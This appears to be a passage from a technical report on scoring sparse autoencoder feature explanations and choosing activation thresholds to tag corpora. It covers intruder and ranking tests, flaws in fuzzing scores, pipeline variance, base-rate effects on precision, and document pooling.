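accuracy = (1 − q⁵) / (5 (1 − q))

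| Passages with the common pattern | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 60% | 46% |

An accuracy of 65% would therefore mean that just under 80% of passages contain a pattern. Real evaluators also miss patterns, which would make the true share higher.

### When the meaning changes with strength

Intruder detection takes all four activating passages from the same decile, so it cannot show whether different deciles share a meaning. A feature might respond strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to Alcatraz. Four passages about Alcatraz would make the intruder easy to find, but the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would still be wrong for all of them.

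Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second test in which all five passages activate the feature, but one, the intruder, comes from a different activation decile. If a feature is simply on or off for a single concept, the evaluator should do no better than chance at finding the intruder. If it measures the degree of something, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, regardless of which of the two the intruder comes from.

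In 51% of trials, Llama 3.1 70B identified the one passage from the lowest activation decile among four from the highest. When most of the passages came from a low decile, it almost never did better than chance, and it identified a single strongly activating passage only about 13% of the time. The paper concludes that most of the features cannot be both on-or-off and limited to one meaning, and it finds no clear evidence of features that measure degree.

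The asymmetry would make sense if strong activations resemble each other and weak ones are a mixture. Suppose every passage in the strongest decile shows the main pattern, and so does a share q of the weakest decile. A weak intruder among strong passages then stands out unless it also shows the pattern, which gives an accuracy of

(1 − q) + 0.2q

An accuracy of 51% requires q to be about 61%. When the roles are reversed, the strong intruder looks normal, and the evaluator picks an odd passage among the weak ones instead. With the same q, accuracy would be only about 3% if odd passages occur independently of one another. The observed accuracy is 13%, so 61% is at best a rough estimate, but the model does explain how a capable evaluator can do worse than chance.

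Another test in the same study uses less compute. It replaces the evaluator with an embedding model, which represents similar passages as similar vectors. The test compares a passage's average similarity to other passages of its own kind with its average similarity to passages of the opposite kind. Active passages were again easier to recognise in the higher deciles. But when the test compared deciles with each other, the area under the ROC curve was close to the chance level of 0.5, except in comparisons with the highest decile, where it was 0.64 to 0.70.

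Paulo and Belrose suspect that the active token carries most of the information about activation strength and that the surrounding text is similar across deciles. If so, a label about the subject of a passage might lose less accuracy at weak activations than a label about a particular word. The evidence is thin because the embedding model has only 22 million parameters and cannot interpret the markers around active tokens. Its scores correlated with the human results at only 0.48.

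### Several concepts in one feature

We can also compare how strongly a feature activates on texts already labelled by subject. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* with five labelled datasets, including news articles classed as world, sports, business or science. Some features had almost the same distribution of activations for every class, while others responded to several classes but at clearly different strengths.

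Their separability score measures how far apart these distributions are. For k concepts, it is

D = √[ (H(M) − average of H(f_i)) / log₂ k ]

Here f_i is the distribution of activations for concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, suppose 80% of a feature's activations on sports are weak and 80% of its activations on business are strong. The average distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and the two original distributions have 0.72 bits each, so D is √0.28, or 0.53.

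The paper compares two JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with the individual entries of the model's own activation vectors:

| Dataset | Model's own activations | About 16,000 features | About 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
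| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Dictionary features separate the concepts better, and the larger dictionary does so on every dataset. Some of the improvement may come from features that activate on only one class, because the paper gives these a score of 1 whatever their activations look like. The scores therefore do not measure how accurate a label is at a given activation strength.

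The same distributions do, however, give the probability of a concept at an exact activation a. Fereidouni and colleagues calculate it as

P(concept i | a) = p(a | concept i) / [p(a | concept 1) + … + p(a | concept k)]

This is the curve from the beginning of the report, assuming that all k concepts are equally common. Suppose activations near 90 have a density of 0.03 for business articles and 0.005 for each of the other three classes. An article with an activation near 90 then has a 67% probability of being about business. If only 1% of the articles in a corpus are about business, that probability falls to 6%.

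Fereidouni and colleagues use this probability to remove a concept from the model's processing. They reduce an activation most where it is typical of that concept and leave it nearly unchanged where it is more typical of others. With this method, dictionary features allowed more selective removal than the model's own activations in 38 of 40 comparisons. When every activation of the chosen features was instead set to zero, dictionary features allowed more selective removal in only 19 of 40. Activation strength therefore contains information about the concept that is lost when features are treated as either on or off.

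A threshold captures only part of this information. If sports articles produce activations around 60 and business articles around 90, a threshold of 75 isolates the business articles well. No threshold isolates the sports articles, because any threshold low enough to include them also includes the business articles. The user would also need an upper limit.

### Ranking passages by strength

Zhang and Wang test whether an explanation predicts activation strength. In each question, a language model is given the explanation and three passages, one each from the low, medium and high parts of the feature's activation distribution, and must rank them by activation strength. Only a completely correct order counts, so random guessing would be right 1 time in 6, or about 17%.

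They designed this test partly to catch features with several meanings. In their example, a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample may well contain neither, in which case the explanation "Socrates" would look perfect.

The ranking test can detect errors that yes-or-no scoring misses. Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic features and swapped the medium and high activations in the features' explanations without changing when each feature was on. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, compared with at most 22 for yes-or-no scoring.

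But a good ranking score does not rule out a second meaning at weak activations. If the feature responds strongly to Socrates and weakly to Los Angeles, a judge given the explanation "Socrates" will correctly rank the Los Angeles passage last. This raises the explanation's score even though the explanation does not account for the Los Angeles activation. Paulo and Belrose's test with passages from different deciles would reveal the problem, because Los Angeles would stand out among four passages about Socrates.

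Conversely, a feature can score near chance despite having one meaning. If a feature responds only to Arabic script and its activation strength varies for reasons unrelated to the label, a judge cannot use the explanation to rank three Arabic passages by strength. The low score would not matter to someone who only wants to tag Arabic text.

### Features with low maximum activations

A feature's weak activations may be less clear than its strong ones, and features that never activate strongly may be less clear than features that do. These are separate problems that need different remedies.

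Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second claim in *From What to How*. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 30,000 features on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then measured each feature's clarity, or how visually similar its most strongly activating images are. Across the 17,455 features with enough activations to analyse, clarity correlated at 0.75 with activation on the top 20 images. Most features had both low activations and low clarity.

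Every feature's direction is scaled to length 1, so an activation is the amount that the feature adds to the model's vector, and activations can be compared across features. But clarity depends only on the top images, so the correlation cannot show what happens to one feature as its activation falls.

An invented example shows how pooling features can confuse the two claims. Feature A has 1,000 activations spread evenly from 0 to 20, and its label is correct for 90% of them at every strength. Feature B has 1,000 activations spread evenly from 0 to 2, and its label is correct for 30% of them at every strength. When the two are pooled, labels are correct for 35% of activations below 2 and 90% of those above 2. A common threshold of 2 raises the pooled precision only because it discards all of feature B's activations, along with a tenth of feature A's. Raising the threshold for either feature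 alone would not improve its precision.

Studies that use each feature's own deciles avoid this confusion, because every feature contributes equally to each band.

Zhang and Wang's results at first seem opposite to those for CLIP. They tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders and ranked them by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature provides. The most dominant quarter had an average ranking accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was largest for BatchTopK, where accuracy was 61.5% in the most dominant quarter and 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders showed no significant difference.

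But dominance and maximum activation are different properties. A feature can be dominant because it is moderately active on many tokens, while a rare feature with a very high maximum may contribute little on average. The gap persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active about equally often, so frequency alone does not explain it. Their score also depends on ranking weak, medium and strong examples, whereas clarity in the CLIP study depends only on the strongest.

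### The size of the fall

In the human intruder test, which gives the clearest figures for a single feature's activation range, accuracy was 78% in the highest deciles and 65% overall. If accuracy fell evenly from 78% in the top decile, an average of 65% would put the bottom decile at about 52%. Paulo and Belrose report a gap of up to 20% between the top and bottom deciles, which would put the bottom decile at 58% if they mean percentage points, or 65% if they mean a relative difference. All three estimates are well over twice the chance level of 20%.

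These are estimates of coherence. A particular label can score lower if it misses a pattern that the weak activations share, and a better label would then recover some of the lost accuracy. Humans scored below 30% across all deciles on one feature in seven. Accuracy on those features was already close to chance, so neither a new label nor a higher threshold is likely to help much.

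## Errors in the scores themselves

An explanation's score depends partly on the test. A poor explanation can score well if the test contains other clues to the right answers or its non-activating passages are too easy to reject. A weak scorer, too few test passages or incorrect activations can give a good explanation a low score.

Wrong activations are easy to produce by accident. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the activations of GPT-2 features with and without the special token that normally opens a text. The recomputed values had a median correlation of 0.98 with the published ones when the token was included and 0.08 when it was left out. Without the token, the first real token accounted for a median of 84% of a feature's total activation. Almost any explanation would have failed if tested against these faulty activations.

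### Fuzzing answers that need no explanation

Chen's main finding is that a simple rule can pass many fuzzing tests without using the explanation. Chen took 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores test results for features. Each feature has 20 activating passages with the active tokens marked, and five non-activating passages with arbitrary tokens marked.

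Neuronpedia cuts the activating passages as 17-token windows around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the middle (ninth) token in 91.3% of them. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's maximum activation, which nearly always includes the middle token. In the non-activating passages it picks positions at random, but it restarts the random number generator from the same seed for each passage. It therefore marks the same positions every time, and these almost never include the middle token.

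The number of markers is a clue too. In activating passages, the software marks only the stronger active tokens. In each non-activating passage, it places as many markers as the average number of all active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. Activating passages have 1.9 markers on average, compared with 3.6 for non-activating ones.

Chen tested rules that use only the markers, on Neuronpedia's data and on passages built with delphi, EleutherAI's current software:

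| Test data | Rule for answering "yes" | Balanced accuracy of rule | Balanced accuracy of language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Middle token has a marker | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Number of markers differs from the non-activating passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Middle token has a marker | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Number of markers differs from the non-activating passages | 0.981 | 0.794 |
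| delphi, 50 features | 25th token has no marker | 0.978 | – |
| delphi, 50 features | Number of markers differs from the non-activating passages | 0.944 | – |

The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and can have their peak anywhere, so the middle token is almost useless for telling activating passages from non-activating ones, but the number of markers still distinguishes them. Delphi no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating passage and marks that token in only 4.3% of activating ones.

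The delphi rule therefore accepts 95.7% of activating passages and rejects all non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Chen proves that no rule based on the markers alone can have a balanced accuracy above ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' marker patterns, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. If each non-activating passage were given the marker positions of a random activating passage of the same length, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

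Neuronpedia does not store the marker positions, so Chen rebuilt them from the software and had to infer which version had run. If the positions in the non-activating passages had been truly random, 3.6 markers among 17 tokens would include the middle token about 21% of the time. The middle-token rule would then score 0.880 and beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule based on the number of markers does not depend on these positions.

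### Whether scorers follow the cues

Language models may not exploit these cues, even though a rule can. The best evidence comes from passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 features on Neuronpedia provide only 16 of these per scorer, consisting of 11 activating passages without a marker in the middle and five non-activating passages with one. The three scorers that Chen compared accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating passages and rejected all five non-activating ones. These results rule out heavy reliance on the middle token, but 16 passages are too few to detect a slight bias.

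The evidence on the number of markers is less clear. All three scorers tended to do better on features where that rule also did well, with Spearman correlations of about 0.3. The scorers may have used the cue, or features that respond to only a few tokens may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

A more direct test is to give the scorer another feature's explanation. If the scorer relies on cues, its score should barely change. Chen did this for simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, using 49 GPT-2 features and 64-token windows cut at random positions. Shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models were using the explanations.

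On Neuronpedia's centred windows, Jev scored 0.478 for the same features. A rule that always predicts activity on the middle token scores about 0.72 there and almost zero on the new windows. The fall in Jev's score does not measure the effect of this positional cue exactly, because the new windows are also longer and include more random text. Jev ranked the features similarly on both sets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and Chen's preregistered test did not show that the cue had changed the ranking.

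The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such data. Chen trained a small model with explanations on the centred windows of 360 features to predict which tokens were active. It scored 0.526 on other features, while the same design trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the randomly cut windows, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Passages and tokens in simulation scores

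Simulation has a different weakness when the test mixes a feature's strongest passages with random ones. A simulator can earn much of its score by recognising the strong passages, even if it has no idea which tokens are active in them. Chen separates the two abilities with

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predictions and activations after subtracting each passage's average from both, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. The share of variance that lies between passages is η² for the real activations and η̂² for the predictions. A simulator that gives every token in a passage the same value has η̂ = 1, so the first term is zero and the simulator's score cannot exceed η.

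For 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 study, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and a rule that predicts activity on every token in those passages and nowhere else scores 0.227. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used it. Still, a higher score on this benchmark does not necessarily mean better predictions for individual tokens. Jev beat GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of that came from the second term.

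The second term may matter more to someone who tags whole documents, since they need to find the right passages. But its size here depends on the test's mix of strong and random passages, so it would differ on an ordinary corpus.

### Variation between pipelines

Two research groups can also get different scores for the same features because they make different choices when they set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this by varying five things:

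- the corpus: the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random selections of 10 passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original explanation and three paraphrases
- the autoencoder: a ReLU design, BatchTopK or Matryoshka, a design that nests smaller dictionaries within larger ones

The table gives each one's share of the variance in scores, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

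| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38%, 39% | 50%, 47% | 5%, 5% | 4%, 5% | 2%, 3% |
| Detection | 60%, 46% | 20%, 17% | 11%, 9% | 8%, 13% | 1%, 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48%, 29% | 11%, 8% | 11%, 6% | 29%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Purity (defined below) | 24%, 23% | 63%, 62% | 7%, 9% | 7%, 5% | 0%, 1% |

These figures are approximate, and the paper's main text gives slightly different values for some. Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares appear to leave out differences between features. They also leave out any effect of the scorer, which was always Gemini Flash. The autoencoder's share is still small in every row, although comparing autoencoders is one of the main uses of these scores.

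The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than random sets would, even though both corpora are general text. Some of the variation between corpora may still be real, since a feature for Python code could easily look different on Wikipedia.

The paper also reports the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features, and treats values below 0.5 as poor. When only the draw changed, every score's correlation was below 0.5 on both models, with detection at 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. Paraphrasing had little effect on simulation, which had correlations of 0.86 and 0.93, but fuzzing had only 0.24 and 0.27. A fuzzing score can therefore fall when only the wording changes.

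One Pythia feature received nearly identical explanations in all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the explanations would not have revealed this variation.

Chance could explain much of the instability in detection scores. The test uses ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature. If a scorer accepts 24% of the activating passages and rejects all the others, its expected score is 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.07. Across the Pythia features, detection scores within a draw had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. Using more passages per feature should make the scores more stable.

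Using more passages may not be enough to make simulation scores reliable. The average simulation score over more than 200 Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Independent errors would mostly cancel out over so many features, so something must have affected many of them at once.

### Purity

Purity, a score from the 2025 evaluation framework FADE, measures whether strong activations pick out the concept in the label, so it is more relevant to tagging than the other scores. A language model reads the label and rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly or vaguely present and 2 if it is clear. FADE discards the passages rated 1, ranks the rest by activation and calculates the average precision of that ranking.

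Suppose five passages have activations of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the model rates them 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2. Dropping the third passage, rated 1, leaves the three correct passages in first, second and fourth place. The precision at these places is 1, 1 and 3/4, so purity, the average of the three, is 0.92. If the third passage counted as an error, purity would be 0.87.

Discarding unclear cases avoids arbitrary decisions, but it can make a feature look more precise than it is. For example, a model might well give a score of 1 to the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations on other landmarks. The purity calculation would then exclude text that a user has to accept or reject.

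Purity also depends heavily on the sample. Its average on Pythia ranged from 0.30 to 0.62 across the five draws. Purity values from samples with different base rates are not directly comparable, because average precision depends on the base rate.

### Random and related negatives

The choice of non-activating passages, or negatives, in a test can affect which label looks better, as the "stop" example showed, because random text is easier to reject than related text. A researcher can also use a mix of random and related text.

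Suppose a feature responds to suspension bridges, and a scorer tests a narrow label and a broad one. The narrow label matches 75% of the activating passages, 10% of the related negatives and none of the random negatives. For the broad label, the corresponding figures are 95%, 90% and 1%.

| Share of negatives on related subjects | Balanced accuracy, narrow label | Balanced accuracy, broad label |
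|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 97.0% |
| 24% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 85.0% | 74.8% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 52.5% |

The broad label scores higher if fewer than about a quarter of the negatives are on related subjects, and the narrow one scores higher if more are. Neither result is wrong, because random negatives test whether a label separates the feature's text from ordinary text, while related ones test whether it describes the feature's boundaries.

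Related negatives can also lower the score of a good label. The feature may be off on some passages about suspension bridges, perhaps because its activation there was just below a built-in threshold. If the test includes these passages as negatives, the label "suspension bridges" matches them and loses points. That is fair if the score is meant to show how well the label predicts the feature, but the cause may be the feature's recall rather than the label's wording.

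### The cause of a failure

A low score does not show whether to rewrite the label or stop using the feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that helps researchers decide. It shows 20 activating passages for each feature, five from each quarter of its activations by strength, along with explanations from three language models and their fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The embedding score compares vector representations of the explanation and the passages. The researcher then puts the feature into one of five categories:

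| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Well explained | The explanations fit the pattern in the activating passages. |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a pattern in the form of the words, such as a common prefix. |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared subject or tone. |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern. |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a meaningful boundary. |

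A better explanation could fix missed syntax or context, but the other two failures come from the autoencoder. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". The second feature's explanation, "references to 'state'", was accurate, so testing that feature alone would not have revealed the problem.

Three experts used the tool on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each assigned a final category to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. In the final results, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% had noisy activations. These shares are uncertain because the classifier's labels often differed from those in a reference set of 233 features, which one author had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

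On the same reference set, Kim and colleagues tested a method that uses only automatic measures. It classed 58% of the features with noisy activations as well explained and identified only 10% of them correctly. Its cut-off for the average score was 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives, so a stricter cut-off might have caught more of these features. The experts identified 67% to 87% of them but were also more likely to reject features that the reference set classed as well explained.

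The categories leave out a feature whose label fits the strongest quarter of its activations, with no pattern in the rest. Such a feature cannot count as well explained, because the label has to fit all 20 passages, but it could still be a precise tag with a high threshold.

### Averages over a dictionary

Studies usually score a random sample of features and report the average, which gives a feature that is active on one token in a million the same weight as one that is active on every fifth token. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this average can mislead because it does not penalise a dictionary for having features that are very often active but hard to interpret. They tried weighting each feature's score s_i by p_i, the share of tokens on which the feature is active:

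weighted average = (p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + …) / (p_1 + p_2 + …)

In a hypothetical dictionary, 990 features are each active on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.8, while 10 are each active on 20% of tokens and score 0.5. The average score is 0.80 when every feature counts equally but 0.51 when features are weighted by activation frequency, because the 10 frequent features account for 95% of all activations.

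Unlike the ordinary average, which describes a random feature, the weighted average describes a random activation. It is more relevant to someone who wants to know what is active in a particular sentence, because they will mostly see frequent features. But it could be far too pessimistic for someone who picks a single rare feature as a tag.

The weights also change with the corpus. Smith and colleagues used weighted scores to compare autoencoders for chat models, so features more common in chat text got more weight. They found the results hard to interpret because the scores depended so much on the dataset.

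### What a published score should state

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes that studies report at least the corpus, the explainer, how the activating passages were chosen, the number of independent draws and one measure of stability. Chen adds that each score should appear next to the best result, on the same passages, of a rule that does not use the explanation. Scoring shuffled explanations is also useful because it tests the scorer itself.

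To judge a particular label, a user needs some further details:

- the scorer's name and version
- the source of the non-activating passages, and whether any were on related subjects
- confirmation that the explainer did not see the test passages (with delphi, Chen found that 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature had also gone to the explainer)
- the number of passages for this feature and the results in each activation band
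- the shares of activating and non-activating passages that the label matched, reported separately

The last item matters because labels with the same balanced accuracy can produce tags with very different precision. Suppose one label matches 60% of the activating passages and none of the others, while a second matches 95% and 35%. Both score 80%. If the test covers the whole activation range and the scorer is accurate, tagging every passage with activation above zero would be right about 60% of the time with the first label and 95% with the second, which is much broader.

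## Choosing a threshold for tagging a corpus

The best threshold for tagging a corpus depends on how rare the concept is and on what the tags are for, so the same feature may need different thresholds in different corpora.

### Precision and the base rate

Let π be the concept's base rate and r the recall of the tagging rule. Let q be the rule's false-positive rate, the share of documents without the concept that it flags. In a corpus of N documents, πN contain the concept, and the rule flags rπN of them. It also flags q(1 − π)N of the other documents. Precision is the first of these two numbers divided by their sum, and N cancels:

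precision = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π))

Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million contain the concept, so π is 1%. An invented feature gives these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall r | False-positive rate q | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 0.26 |
| Middle | 70% | 0.5% | 7,000 | 4,950 | 59% | 0.64 |
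| High | 40% | 0.02% | 4,000 | 198 | 95% | 0.56 |

At the low threshold, the rule wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 documents without the concept, which gives 5.5 false positives for every true positive. On a test set with equal numbers of documents with and without the concept, precision at the same threshold would be r / (r + q), or 95%.

The formula is simpler in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / q) × π / (1 − π)

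The ratio r / q is a likelihood ratio, like the ones for Arabic script. It is 18 at the low threshold, 140 at the middle one and 2,000 at the high one. With a base rate of 1%, a precision of 90% requires a ratio of at least 891. If the concept were ten times rarer, the ratio would have to be about ten times as high, and the high threshold would have a precision of only 67%.

This equation converts precision on a test set into precision on a corpus with a different base rate. It assumes that r and q stay the same, but they may change if the corpus has a different mix of documents, as with the newspaper archive in the Arabic-script example.

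### The threshold that F1 selects

In the invented corpus, F1 is highest at the middle threshold, where about two in five tags are wrong. A user who wants few wrong tags would choose the high threshold and accept losing 6,000 documents.

The threshold with the best F1 also changes with the base rate, even if r and q do not:

| Base rate | F1, low threshold | F1, middle threshold | F1, high threshold |
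|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Someone who maximises F1 on a balanced set of labelled documents will therefore choose the low threshold. On the corpus with a base rate of 1%, 85% of the resulting tags will be wrong.

Even at the correct base rate, the best F1 comes at a threshold where many of the weakest tags are wrong. F1 is equal to

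2 × true positives / (flagged documents + documents with the concept)

Suppose a user flags one more document, with probability p of containing the concept. On average, this adds 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if p is more than half the current F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.64, the threshold that achieves it is the activation at which only about 32% of documents contain the concept.

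The three thresholds show the same effect. Moving from the high to the middle threshold adds 7,752 documents, of which 39% contain the concept. That is more than half the F1 score of 0.56, so F1 rises. Moving to the low threshold adds another 46,550 documents, of which 4% contain the concept, so F1 falls.

A user who can compare the two kinds of mistake does not need F1. If a wrong tag costs c₁ and a missed document costs c₂, flagging a document costs (1 − p)c₁ on average, and leaving it untagged costs pc₂. Flagging is cheaper when

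p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a wrong tag is nine times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is the activation at which 90% of documents contain the concept, and if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong tag, it is the activation at which 10% do.

### From tokens to documents

Combining a document's token activations into one score is called pooling. The table applies four pooling rules to invented documents and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge:

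| Document | Tokens | Active tokens | Maximum | Sum | Mean | Tokens above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item that mentions the bridge once | 100 | 1, with activation 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Guide to other landmarks | 5,000 | 100, with activation 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Essay about the bridge | 5,000 | 60, with activation 8 | 8 | 480 | 0.096 | 60 |

The maximum gives the news item and the essay the same score, which is correct if the tag means "mentions the bridge". If it means "is mainly about the bridge", the count separates the two better. The sum ranks the guide above the news item because 100 weak activations add up to more than a single strong one. The mean corrects for length, but it can give a low score to a long document with a brief mention.

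As noted earlier, longer documents have more chances of a wrong tag under the maximum. With a false-positive rate of e per token and independent errors, the probability for a document of n tokens is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Here are the results for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, along with those for a rule that requires two tokens above the threshold:

| Tokens in document | Wrong tag if one token is enough | Wrong tag if two are necessary |
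|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 26% |

A feature would need an error rate per token of about 1 in 5 million to reach the high threshold's false-positive rate of 0.02% on documents of 1,000 tokens. A feature can therefore look very accurate on single tokens and still tag documents poorly.

Errors in real text are unlikely to be independent. An article about Alcatraz may activate the bridge feature on dozens of tokens, while most other articles never activate it. When false activations cluster like this, the same number of them causes fewer documents to be tagged wrongly than if they were independent, but requiring two active tokens before tagging a document helps much less.

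Longer documents also have higher recall when they are scored by their maximum activation. If each mention of the bridge has a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold, a document with five mentions has an 83% chance of getting the tag. Cutting documents into passages of equal size and tagging the passages can limit the effect of length. A document's score can then be the share of its passages that have the tag.

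*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) tags a biology textbook sentence by sentence. A sentence gets a feature's tag if the feature's maximum activation in that sentence exceeds a threshold specific to the feature. A paragraph, subchapter or chapter gets the tag if any of its sentences has it. If a feature had a false-positive rate of 0.1% per sentence and its errors were independent, a 500-sentence chapter without the concept would have a 39% chance of getting the tag. The paper links features that often tag the same unit of text, so errors in long chapters could link unrelated concepts.

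Before tagging, Winnicki and colleagues remove features that are not specific to biology. They compare each feature's activity in the biology textbook with its activity in a history and a geology textbook, then check whether the described concept is visible in the biology text. These steps should remove many features for punctuation or general academic prose, but a feature that passes can still have too low a threshold.

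### Rules for setting the threshold

Without labelled documents, a user has to set the threshold from the activations alone. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) describes three ways to do this in a system that blocks harmful prompts. The first sets the threshold at a fixed percentile of each feature's activations, such as the 90th, 95th or 99th. The second uses the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations, and the third uses the highest activation in the data. Under the third rule, a feature flags nothing in the data used to set the threshold, and it flags new text only if its activation exceeds that maximum.

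The following table shows the results of applying several rules to the suspension bridge feature, which is active on 1,000 of 100,000 documents. As before, the means and standard deviations are calculated as if every activation were at the midpoint of its interval.

| Rule | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-zero activation | 0 | 30% | 75% |
| Fixed value of 4 for every feature | 4 | 88% | 26% |
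| 20% of the feature's maximum | 2 | 65% | 49% |
| 95th percentile of non-zero activations | 6 | 98% | 12% |
| 95th percentile over all documents | 0 | 30% | 75% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations, active documents | 7.3 | 98–100% | 4–12% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations, all documents | 0.8 | 30–65% | 49–75% |
| Best F1 on labelled documents | 2 | 65% | 49% |

A percentile threshold depends heavily on whether the calculation includes zeros. The feature is off on 99% of documents, so the 95th percentile over all documents is zero. Aswal and Hudelot's formula takes the quantile over every token position in the data, so even the 99th percentile is zero for a feature active on fewer than 1% of tokens.

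Setting the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean over all documents also gives rare features lower thresholds than common ones, although a rare concept needs a higher threshold to reach the same precision. If the suspension bridge feature were active on 10% of documents instead of 1%, with the same distribution of strengths, its threshold would rise from 0.8 to 2.6.

A threshold set at a fraction of the maximum activation adapts to each feature's scale, but it depends on the single strongest document, as do the edges of activation intervals. Doubling that document's activation would cut recall from 49% to 26%. A threshold set at a high percentile of the non-zero activations is more stable, but it flags a fixed share of the active documents regardless of how many of them the label fits.

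If a histogram has two peaks, the user can put the threshold in the valley between them. In the earlier interference example, the valley would be at about 2.5, close to the threshold of 2 that worked well. This rule may also work for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, if its activations fall into a weak and a strong group, as AIZI estimated. It doesn't apply to the suspension bridge feature, which has no second peak. A valley shows only that the activations form two groups, so someone still has to read the strong group to check whether it matches the label.

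### Features that are simply on or off

The simplest rule, counting any non-zero activation, works well in some classifiers that combine thousands of features. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), using Google's Gemma 2 models and tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens and binarized the sums, replacing each with 1 or 0. A logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, predicted the class from these values.

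Their formula outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 1, but they also describe the output as showing whether the feature was active above zero. The dictionaries use JumpReLU, so the two cutoffs give the same result for any feature with a built-in threshold of at least 1.

Binarized features did better than word counts and than a classifier trained on the model's own activations at the last token, but the advantage was not consistent. On multilingual toxicity at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the autoencoder features scored 0.794 and the model's activations 0.792. Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token before adding them up. Without binarization, this sometimes worked slightly better than binarizing all the features, but it took more computation.

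These results show that the on-or-off values of many features together retain much of the information that a classifier needs. They do not show that a single feature makes a good tag at a threshold near zero, because a classifier can give an imprecise feature little weight and use others, whereas a tag depends on one feature. Summing also lets weak activations accumulate, so longer documents exceed a cut-off of 1 on the sum more easily.

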